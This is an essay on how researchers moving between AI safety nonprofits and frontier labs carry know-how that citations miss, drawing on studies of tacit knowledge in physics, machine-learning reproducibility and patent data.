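# How the movement of researchers carries ideas between AI safety groups and frontier labs

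## What moves when a researcher changes employer

Methods for making AI systems safe pass between organisations partly through researchers who move between AI safety groups and frontier labs. Frontier labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable general AI models. Safety groups are nonprofits, university teams and government institutes that work on making AI systems safe. Much of this work is called alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Economists call it a knowledge flow when people in one organisation use something they learned in another, and a spillover if the receiver does not fully pay the source.

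People who study how ideas move usually follow the chain of citations in papers or patents. Citations are convenient evidence, but someone who takes a job at a lab and starts using a familiar method there may never have occasion to cite anything. This is a problem for attribution studies, in which investigators try to determine which people, groups or works caused a research result and how much each contributed. A funder who wants to know whether a nonprofit's work changed anything inside OpenAI needs such a study, but will get a wrong answer from citations if the influence came mainly through someone taking a job there.

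### The organisations and the kinds of move

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field organises itself, traces the close ties between METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and other safety groups, frontier labs and government. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. The Alignment Research Center's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, when the article appeared. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, also came from OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs.

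The simplest kind of move is a permanent hire. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds safety work and is now called Coefficient Giving, to help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Researchers also move in the other direction. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained why he left Anthropic for METR. Others move from one lab to another.

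Researchers sometimes leave to found a new organisation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021. Unlike a single recruit, a founding team already knows how to work together, so its shared habits can survive the move.

A fellowship lasts for a fixed term. The best-known programme is MATS, which connects early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. On a sabbatical, the researcher works elsewhere while the old employer keeps the job open. A return is a move back to a former employer. Sabbaticals and returns should have separate entries in any record of moves because the same person carries knowledge in both directions, and a study that records only the outward move will miss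 what they bring back.

Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators have also gained access to labs without changing employer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" at the company, with the aim of helping outside evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. An evaluator who spends months inside a lab will learn a good deal about how it works, but a study based on job histories would show no move.

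### Tacit and codified knowledge

The idea that some knowledge needs a person to carry it goes back largely to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) began with the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance even though she usually cannot explain how, or explains it wrongly. In his account, she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. If she turned her whole attention to those acts, the performance would fail.

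Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by her own intelligent effort, and that the teacher could not have told her what she finds in doing so. This was his answer to the objection that knowledge must be tellable if people can teach it. His medical example is closer to research than the bicycle is. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside, under someone who already can. A researcher who can tell from the early output of a training run that it is going wrong probably has this kind of knowledge.

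Writers on innovation use "tacit knowledge" more loosely than Polanyi did. They mean know-how that nobody has written down, or that nobody can, and that people learn by working with someone who has it. Codified knowledge is what people have set down in papers, code, data or manuals that a stranger can use. The looser sense of "tacit" is more useful for tracing knowledge flows, but it covers two cases that differ a lot in practice. People can share a merely unwritten detail through a better appendix or a phone call, without anyone changing jobs. Only know-how that is hard or impossible to write down needs prolonged contact. Polanyi thought the line between tacit and explicit knowledge could shift, since a person who studies the particulars of a skill makes part of it explicit. He also held that understanding any text depends on tacit knowledge the reader brings to it, so readers understand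 even a published method differently.

### Five things a mover may carry

When people say that knowledge travels with a person, most of them mean skill at making a method work. This includes knowing the order of the steps, which settings matter, and what a result that is too good to be true looks like. The sociologist Harry Collins did the classic study of this skill, among physicists trying to build copies of a laser.

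Knowledge of what failed, by contrast, is easy to write down. A page listing six variants that did not work would save an outside researcher months. Researchers rarely write that page because they get little credit for it, so the knowledge stays with the people who ran the experiments. It is also harder to trace than anything else a researcher brings to a new employer, because when a lab avoids a dead end on a new colleague's advice, there is no experiment or result to cite.

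A researcher also brings judgement about which problems matter. Carlsmith's work at Open Philanthropy, for example, was partly about this. He joined and later led a team that investigated and documented the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities, with a special focus on advanced AI. Anthropic's staff could read the team's published reports without hiring anybody, but they could not learn from the reports how he would judge questions they didn't cover. A document meant to shape an AI model's character presumably raises many such questions.

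Unpublished results are often fully written down, for example as a table of numbers in an internal document. A researcher who changes employer could easily share them but needs permission to do so, and her contract may forbid it.

Contacts are an easily overlooked form of knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a widely used study of how firms learn from outside, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that an organisation's critical knowledge includes knowing who knows what, who can help with which problem, and who could use a new finding. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that everything is much easier with someone he can simply message than with a stranger. Contacts also outlast the move. A researcher who has gone to a lab still talks to her old colleagues, and what she can tell them reaches her former employer. Through this reverse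 flow, the organisation she left may gain something from her move as well as losing her.

### Why a lab might hire when it cannot buy

A lab would have difficulty buying what a nonprofit knows without hiring its staff. Arrow (1962) explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. A nonprofit would therefore have to reveal why its method works in order to show a lab that the explanation was worth buying. Arrow suggested that a buyer could instead rely on the average value of that class of information in the past. Hiring looks a lot like this. A lab's managers cannot inspect what a candidate knows, but they can use her record to estimate its likely value and pay her accordingly.

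Arrow also wrote that information spreads when staff move between firms. He thought legal protection could only partly stop information from leaking, because it is so hard to define a piece of information and distinguish it from similar ones. Any productive use of the information also reveals some of it. In his view, once information exists and costs nothing to pass on, society does best if everyone has it, but the leakage weakens the incentive to produce it in the first place.

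Arrow was writing about firms that want to profit from inventions. A safety nonprofit usually wants labs to adopt its methods, so a researcher taking them to a lab is closer to success than to theft. The lab pays her a salary but pays her former employer nothing, so the transfer of ideas is a spillover. The nonprofit still has to persuade donors that it achieved something, and the best evidence is inside the lab.

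### What the receiver needs to know already

Hiring a researcher does not guarantee that the new employer will absorb what they know. Cohen and Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows in related areas, and they based this argument on research into individual learning. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming, partly because they understood what the constructs were for.

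An organisation's capacity to use outside knowledge is more than the sum of its members' capacities. A specialist who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues achieves little unless they have enough background to understand it. For this reason, Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could acquire absorptive capacity simply by recruiting. Much of what makes outside knowledge usable is particular to the firm, such as its routines, its unusual needs, and who does what, and newcomers learn it only by working there. They cite a finding that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate. They also describe a trap they call lockout, in which a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and its people lose the ability to see which developments matter. They then see no reason to start investing again, and catching up becomes more expensive the longer they wait.

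They had industrial companies in mind, with separate research, manufacturing and marketing arms. Some of the barriers are probably lower between safety groups and labs, since both train people in much the same techniques and many of those people have already worked on both sides. Knowledge of a lab's private training code, though, is highly specific to that lab.

Absorptive capacity, a lab's ability to use outside knowledge, makes the effect of a hire hard to measure. A lab with a strong safety team can make good use of a recruit, but that team could also have learned her method from her papers or developed it independently. A lab with no such team needs her far more but is less able to use what she knows. The moves that transfer knowledge most smoothly may well be ones that made little difference.

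### Why alignment ideas go uncited

Alignment researchers often do not write papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier. Hilton pointed out that people who expect human-level AI within a couple of years may feel they do not have time to write papers. Many instead post on LessWrong, a community forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where replies come quickly. Authors can cite forum posts, but many do not bother, and a database that indexes papers may miss the posts.

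David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once collected the reasons that researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding the usual venues. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. This fits a field in which knowledge moves by conversation. Inside the labs, company review also keeps some work in internal documents that outsiders can't read or cite.

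*Transformer* also reports that safety researchers in the Bay Area commonly have close friends, partners and former coworkers in one another's offices or at a frontier lab. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, says that one reason for doing interviews is that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation at labs and coworking spaces. This is an insider's testimony, and it concerns broad opinions about strategy more than technical methods. Neither source counts how many methods go unrecorded. Machine-learning researchers also post many preprints, papers released before peer review, which include references as other papers do. The written record is therefore thin and uneven, and a study that relies on it will cover groups that write papers much better than groups that share their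 ideas in conversation.

### One technique by three routes

Suppose Ines, a researcher at a nonprofit, invents a monitor, a small AI model that reads the log of a larger model's actions and flags anything that looks like sabotage. The recipe is to train the monitor on a mix of real and staged logs. Ines also knows that training fails unless the staged logs are added late, and that two cheaper versions don't work. Her monitor cuts every log into pieces of 1,700 words, only because that was what fit in the memory of a computer the nonprofit once owned. This example and its numbers are made up.

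In one version, the nonprofit publishes the recipe and Ines stays. Engineers at a lab read the paper, waste some months by adding the staged logs too early, and have a working monitor after five months. They publish their results and cite the nonprofit. In a second version, the nonprofit never writes anything up and the lab hires Ines. She has the monitor running in six weeks, and the lab mentions it in a safety report that has no references. In a third version, the nonprofit publishes the recipe and the lab hires Ines. Her new colleagues have read the paper before she arrives, so the monitor works within a month, and they publish an article together that cites the paper.

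| Route | Time to a working monitor | Citations of the nonprofit | What reached the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 5 months | 1 | The written recipe |
| Hire alone | 1.5 months | 0 | The recipe, Ines's skill, the known failures |
| Paper and hire | 1 month | 1 | All of these, plus a text her colleagues could study |

The citation count is the same for the paper alone as for the paper and the hire together, although the lab got its monitor four months sooner with Ines there. Analysts often exclude self-citations, which would reduce the count for the combined route to zero if Ines co-wrote the nonprofit's paper. The count for the hire alone is zero even without that exclusion. If the lab later publishes an article on the monitor, everyone who builds on it will cite the lab, and the idea will seem to have begun there.

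Two questions about this lab need separate answers. Did the method travel with the person? Would the lab have had it anyway?

The 1,700-word pieces help show whether the method moved from the nonprofit to the lab. They are a distinguishing detail, an arbitrary or unpublished feature that shows where someone learned a method. If the nonprofit's paper leaves the figure out and the lab's monitor splits its logs into 1,700-word pieces, somebody almost certainly brought the figure to the lab, probably Ines.

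The same detail doesn't show whether the lab would have had a monitor anyway. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the paper, the person or the move. If the lab's own team would have reached an equivalent monitor in eight months, hiring Ines without the paper would have saved six and a half months, the paper without Ines would have saved three, and the two together would have saved seven. The separate savings add up to more than the joint one, so dividing the credit requires a rule, which a later section supplies. If the lab's team was only two months away, Ines still brought the method, as the 1,700-word pieces show, but her move gained the lab about two weeks.

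A lab can also owe the nonprofit a great deal when nobody has changed jobs, if it built the monitor from the paper and would never have thought of it otherwise. A missing citation does not show that a new colleague brought the idea, because the lab's engineers may have reinvented it, and the two cases may look the same from outside. Transformer reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute, pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

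## How techniques spread by personal contact in physics

It is easier to tell whether a paper could teach a method when some people have tried to learn it from the paper alone. Physics has three well-studied cases: a laser, a measurement on sapphire crystals, and a way of using drawings to organise long calculations. Each technique had written instructions, and a sociologist or historian later worked out who had managed to use it and how they had learned it.

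### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At high pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly, and nobody had announced a laser that worked above about half an atmosphere. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced one that ran at full atmospheric pressure, using pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called it the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. The laboratory had been running versions of it in secret since 1968. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

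Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, five at universities and two run by the government. He interviewed people at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique, because its laser either worked or didn't. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam from a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

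Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

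Authors withheld some of the knowledge from their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". University groups that saw each other as competitors let visitors in but answered only the questions the visitors thought to ask.

In other cases the people with the knowledge did not realise they had it. In the interview with Physics Today, Collins said that anyone building the laser from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead from it to the top electrode too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser would not work. People who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and did not need to know why it was there.

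Contact could also show people which instructions to ignore. One laboratory that already had a working laser handed out equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that received the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the British groups would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

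He mapped twelve transfers of the technique between laboratories. Four involved someone moving for an extended period, for a fellowship, a student placement or work at the source laboratory. The other eight happened through visits and calls, so a study of job histories would have missed them.

Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. The British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Most of the British groups learned the technique through personal contact, but a strong laboratory might have developed something similar fairly soon anyway. He admitted, too, that he had picked a field that suited his argument unusually well, since it was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

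### What questionnaires and citations left out

Collins argued against sociologists such as Diana Crane, who mapped groups of scientists by sending out questionnaires and counting citations. He had found his seven laboratories by asking at each one for the names of others, and he checked the list in three other ways. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country found three of the seven, a check of research grant applications found four, and a search for papers citing the original articles found one.

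The citation search was done early, about eighteen months after the first news of the laser. By the time the study was written, at least two of the laboratories had cited the original papers. Others had published results from the laser but cited only papers in other fields, because they used the laser to study something else. A citation analysis would have sorted the group into separate networks for gas lasers, plasma physics and spectroscopy.

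His main objection would hold even if the coverage were perfect. To cite a source or name one on a form, a scientist has to pick out a distinct piece of knowledge and remember where it came from. Collins's example was school algebra. You can say that a certain teacher taught you to solve equations in a certain week, but not that he taught you to use symbols that week, because you built up that ability over years and could not list the rules you follow. He thought much of what scientists learn from each other is like the use of symbols, so both methods record only articulated knowledge, the part that people can put into words.

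They do not record even that part very well. Collins quoted a theoretical physicist as saying that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. He also drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who had argued that ideas pass between separate groups mostly through casual acquaintances. People filling in a form are least likely to think of these acquaintances.

This is a strong argument against treating a lack of citations as a lack of influence, but a weaker one against asking people, since Collins relied on interviews himself. His questions were unusually specific, though. The lasers differed visibly between laboratories, so he could informally use these distinguishing details to ask who had learned what from whom.

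### Measuring the quality factor of sapphire

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors, and sapphire looked like the best candidate. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs in sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists began to doubt the Russian figures.

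*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally succeeded. The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration decay. Friction in the thread, the clamp or the remaining air drains energy from the crystal and makes the reading too low, so the experimenter needs skill to keep those losses small.

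Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian experimenter whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow group were convinced that the Russian results were right because they had seen how careful the work was and how reliably Checkhov could predict the effect of a change. He left them a piece of sapphire, and after three weeks and 20 different suspensions they had measured a Q of only about 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the specimen was not as good as he had said, and they went on believing him. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after working 90 hours together in a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

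Collins concluded that repeating a result builds trust in it, but that people may need to trust it first, or they will give up too soon. Trust was reasonable in this case because nearly every accident in the experiment lowers the reading, so a falsely high figure was unlikely unless someone had cheated. A researcher who has watched a method work at her last employer could give new colleagues the same kind of confidence, which may keep them going through the first month of failures.

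The Glasgow group also learned a lot of practical detail. Checkhov pumped the chamber down for about half as long as they did, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. He used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He hung the crystal on fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used. The thread needed a trace of grease, so he applied lard or ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin was too dry for this, and the group began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used for each run.

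Collins used the case to divide tacit knowledge into five classes, according to why a written account leaves it out. Several of the sapphire examples fit more than one class.

| Class | Why a written account leaves it out | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | How good a vacuum exploratory runs need |
| Mismatched salience | Each side pays attention to different variables, so neither raises the one that matters | The length of the thread |
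| Ostensive | Someone has to show it or point to it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter does it without realising that it matters | Parts of the choice of thread and the clamping |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None, since both groups already shared a scientific language |

Braginsky and two colleagues had put some of this in a book, available in English since 1985. They recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Collins pointed out that a reader could easily mistake the short thread for a simplification in the drawing. They also could not write down how much fat to use, because there are no words for the right amount.

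Unrecognised knowledge can become recognised as people try to repeat each other's work. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists doing replications and found that doing so made the psychologists reflect on the role of skill, experience, judgement and feeling in their science.

An Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian results, using a tungsten wire. Glasgow had repeated them in mid-June. Glasgow clearly learned the method through the visits, but the visits may have brought the result to the West only a few weeks sooner.

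### Feynman diagrams

The history of Feynman diagrams suggests that knowledge often spreads no better through writing in theoretical physics than in experimental physics, even though theorists have no apparatus to prepare.

The diagrams belong to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons. They can exchange any number of photons, and a physicist has to add up the contributions of all the possibilities. Each extra photon makes the contribution roughly 137 times smaller, so she can stop after the first few. Even so, a student of Werner Heisenberg's who attempted the first round of corrections in the 1930s ended up with hundreds of terms, and it was easy to leave one out.

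Richard Feynman's drawings kept track of the terms. A physicist draws every distinct way the particles can exchange a given number of photons. There are nine drawings for two electrons that exchange two photons. She replaces each line and junction in a drawing with a fixed mathematical factor, works out the resulting integral, and then adds up the results for all the drawings.

*Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (Kaiser, 2005) describes how Feynman's diagrams caught on. Feynman presented them in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania, and the talk went badly. Julian Schwinger had already lectured for most of the day on a rival method. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting Feynman, and others wanted to know what rules governed the drawings. Robert Marshak, who was in the audience, later had to ask Feynman to do a calculation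 for him. Early in 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged letters to find out why they each got a different answer to the same problem.

Freeman Dyson was a graduate student at Cornell who had talked with Feynman throughout the spring of 1948 and driven across the country with him that summer. He also attended Schwinger's lectures. Dyson then wrote two articles that gave step-by-step rules for drawing Feynman's diagrams and turning them into equations, both published before Feynman's own papers. In the autumn of 1948 he joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where 11 other junior theorists were also starting. Their new building was not ready, so they worked in one room, where Dyson taught them the technique and organised joint calculations. The postdocs typically stayed two years, then took teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

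Kaiser counted the articles that used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. More than four-fifths came from the Institute's postdocs or people they had trained. Of the 114 authors, the great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had taught, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. *Teaching Feynman's Tools* (Kaiser, 2020), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, adds that 37% of first-time users were graduate students and 45% were postdocs. No textbook on the diagrams appeared until 1955.

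Nearly all early users had personal contact, but these counts do not show that they needed it. Ambitious young theorists wanted to be at Princeton, and many might have learned the diagrams from Dyson's articles if they had gone elsewhere. Better evidence comes from people who had the articles but no teacher. At the University of Pennsylvania, which had nobody from the Princeton network, one of Dyson's first converts had to advise a student to choose another dissertation topic or leave graduate school.

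Kaiser called the Soviet Union a "natural experiment" because the Cold War ruled out personal contact with American physicists from about 1948 to 1954. Soviet journals published no papers using Feynman diagrams until 1952, and only 12 between then and 1954. Aleksei Galanin wrote six of them, after spending a year studying Feynman's and Dyson's papers because he needed the technique for secret work on the hydrogen bomb. So one physicist with a strong reason to persist did learn the diagrams from texts. Others may have used them in secret work without publishing, in which case a count based on journals would be too low.

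Tomonaga Sin-itiro's group in Tokyo received Dyson's preprints from the Japanese physicist Yukawa Hideki, who was then at the Institute, and began using the diagrams after months of study. The group had already been developing similar techniques, which is probably why it could learn from the text.

Feynman diagrams changed as teachers passed them on. Physicists at Cornell, Columbia, Rochester and Chicago drew them differently for different purposes, and Kaiser could match students' drawings to their teachers'. Some features had no function. Feynman slanted his lines, following a convention from diagrams of special relativity, and Kaiser found other physicists doing the same in papers where the slant played no part in the calculation. The slant would be a poor way to tell who taught whom, though, because textbook authors copied it too.

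In *Spreading the tools of theory*, Kaiser, Ito and Hall argued from the American, Japanese and Soviet cases that theoretical skills pass between people in much the same way as laboratory skills. Physicists cited Dyson's articles even more often than Feynman's, so citations would have shown part of how the techniques spread, but not the teaching. Kaiser could trace the teaching partly because graduate students had thanked the postdocs in the acknowledgements of their dissertations, and these acknowledgements were his best evidence.

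### How much machine-learning know-how is tacit

Machine-learning researchers can share far more than a physicist could in 1970. They can post their exact code and settings, along with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that a stranger can run the same model. Similarly, Collins thought that one way a difficult craft becomes routine is that someone packages it in a ready-made version. One of the British laboratories in his laser study bought a TEA laser after failing to build one, but it still did not know how to make one. A group that downloads weights is in the same position. It can use and study the model, but it can't learn from the weights why the developers threw out some of the training data or what they tried before the version that worked.

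Shared code also often fails to run. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites an attempt to run the code from 601 papers on computer systems, in which success rates ranged from 32% to 54% across three categories of attempt. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which introduced a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, reports that many of the codebases its developers examined contained errors or relied on outdated packages.

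*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) tried to replicate 22 AI studies, spending at most 40 working hours on each. It fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. It found that studies were much more likely to hold up when they had shared both code and data, but the replicators had time to finish every experiment in only three of the 22.

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the closest machine learning equivalent to the laser study. Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers from their text, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed, a far better record than the laser builders had. He left out papers by colleagues and close friends because he thought knowing how someone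 communicates could bias the result.

Raff wrote to some of the authors with questions. He reproduced 85% of results when the authors helped and 4% when they did not respond, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference. The report cautions that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. It also notes that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. The effect of the authors' help is therefore probably smaller than the gap suggests, though selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap.

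The authors helped Raff by email. None of them had to host him or move to his laboratory, so they could put what he was missing into words once he asked. In Collins's terms, it was mostly concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, like the timing of the staged logs in the example of Ines's monitor. If this is typical, a lab could learn much of what a nonprofit's papers leave out by exchanging a few messages, as long as it knew what to ask and somebody answered.

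Raff found no significant relation between his success in reproducing a paper and whether its authors had released code. He never opened the code, so this result doesn't show whether code is useful. At most, it suggests that people who release code do not write noticeably clearer papers.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how to make AI research easier to verify, still relies on his figures for the effect of authors' help. It also cites a system of several AI agents that replicates about 45% of the results on a public benchmark. Such systems could become a convenient test of how much of the information needed for replication is in a paper, since an agent that has only the text cannot get help from the authors. However, the replication rate will depend on the model as well as the papers, and any particular figure will soon be out of date.

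Debugging is harder to explain in an email. The 2024 review *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network, LeNet5, 16 times under identical conditions and got accuracies ranging from 8.6% to 99.0%. Someone who trained it once and got 8.6% could not tell whether the code was broken or the run was unlucky, but someone who had trained it many times would have a good idea.

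The Glasgow physicists had the same difficulty before Checkhov taught them to keep trying. Collins proposed that experimenters report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. Machine-learning researchers could easily do this. Reporting these numbers would help most with large models, where a run may cost too much to repeat just to see whether the first one was unlucky.

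None of these studies could examine research taste, the sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort, because they begin with a result that somebody has already chosen to pursue and publish. They also deal mostly with work that a small team can repeat. The attempts to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, are closer to the kind of work that a frontier lab would need to learn about from a new recruit.

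## What patent and paper citations show about moving scientists

Collins and Kaiser each followed a technique closely, by asking people how they had learned it or by reading whom they had thanked. Economists studying how much knowledge scientists in general carry between employers have mostly used patents and papers, because databases hold millions of them in a standard form. These economists infer who influenced whom from the citations in the documents.

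A patent lists its inventors, owner, application date and class of technology. If an inventor appears on one firm's patent and later on another's, economists infer that she changed employers in between. Patents also cite earlier inventions, so if her new employer cites a patent from her old job, economists count the citation as a use of her idea.

Patent records can suggest moves that never happened. Two inventors may share a name, and a firm that buys another can look as if it has hired the other's whole staff. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) used addresses, collaborators and fields of work to tell inventors apart, and had an assistant check the apparent moves by hand. They could date a move only roughly, from the inventor's last patent at the old firm and first at the new one. They assumed the move happened about halfway between the two, and dropped the roughly 30% of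 moves where the gap was longer than four years.

A citation can show that an idea spread even if the person citing the document learned the idea some other way. Singh and Agrawal give the example of a doctoral student who builds on his adviser's ideas and cites the adviser's papers, though he may have learned the ideas by working with the adviser rather than by reading. Still, citations are a noisy measure. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) mentions survey results suggesting that only about half of the citations between patents reflect any flow of knowledge. Patent examiners add many of these citations, whereas applicants supply over 90% of the references from patents to scientific articles.

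### Regions, recruits and unfamiliar fields

Almeida and Kogut (1999) did one of the first such studies, on the semiconductor industry. They took highly cited patents and checked whether the patents citing them came from the same region more often than other patents in the same class did. They also used patent records to trace the inventors' careers. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary, citations were more likely to be local in regions where engineers often changed employers without leaving the area, and less likely where engineers often moved between regions.

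Silicon Valley was the obvious example of an area where people often changed jobs locally. Singh and Agrawal quote Saxenian (1994), who reported that annual staff turnover at electronics firms there exceeded 35% in the 1970s and reached 59% at small firms. Most firms came to accept this turnover as a normal part of doing business there.

However, a pattern across regions does not show that the engineers carried the ideas. Azoulay and colleagues quote the example of Robert Langer, an MIT expert in tissue engineering with more than 120 patents. Many of the patents that cite his come from around Boston. People there may have learned from him, or Boston may just have an unusual number of tissue engineers, or firms may have set up there to be near people like him. Tracing alignment methods through the San Francisco Bay Area would involve the same difficulty, since so many safety researchers and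 frontier labs are there.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) compared recruits with their colleagues at the hiring firm, which partly avoids this problem. According to Singh and Agrawal, the study found that recruits built on ideas from their former employer more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, report that the study also found hiring especially useful to a firm entering a technical area far from its existing work. Geographical distance made no difference to this.

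This could still fit with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs related knowledge before it can use what outsiders know. A hire may matter most when the recruit's field is close enough to the firm's for its people to follow what the recruit tells them, but far enough away that they would not soon have worked it out on their own. If so, a lab would gain little from hiring a nonprofit's researcher whose specialty it already knows well, and more from hiring someone in a field it has only just entered.

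Firms also do not recruit at random. Palomeras and Melero studied inventors at IBM and found that those who did better work were more likely to leave. Inventors whose knowledge depended heavily on what their colleagues knew were less likely to leave, presumably because another employer would have had to hire the team to get much use out of one member. Any study of people who moved therefore overrepresents inventors whose ideas were good enough that others would have cited them anyway, and inventors whose knowledge was easy to take elsewhere.

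### Matched patents and the change after a move

Singh and Agrawal tried to remove the effect of this choice by comparing citations before and after each move. They selected single-inventor patents with application dates between 1981 and 1990 whose inventor moved to another firm three to ten years later. They paired each one with a control patent from the same year and technology class, by an inventor at another firm who did not move in the following 12 years. For both patents in each of the 3,976 pairs, they counted how often the firm that hired the mover cited the patent in each of 12 years.

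They did not take controls from the recruit's old firm, because a recruit probably knows about her former colleagues' inventions and may bring those too. This was sensible, but it means their result covers only the recruit's own inventions. A researcher who leaves a 20-person nonprofit can also take her colleagues' methods with her.

The hiring firms' average citations, per patent per year, were as follows.

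| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Gap between them | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

The rates are very low because they count one firm's citations of one patent in one year. A hiring firm made about 1.4 citations a year for every hundred patents before the move, and about 4 afterwards.

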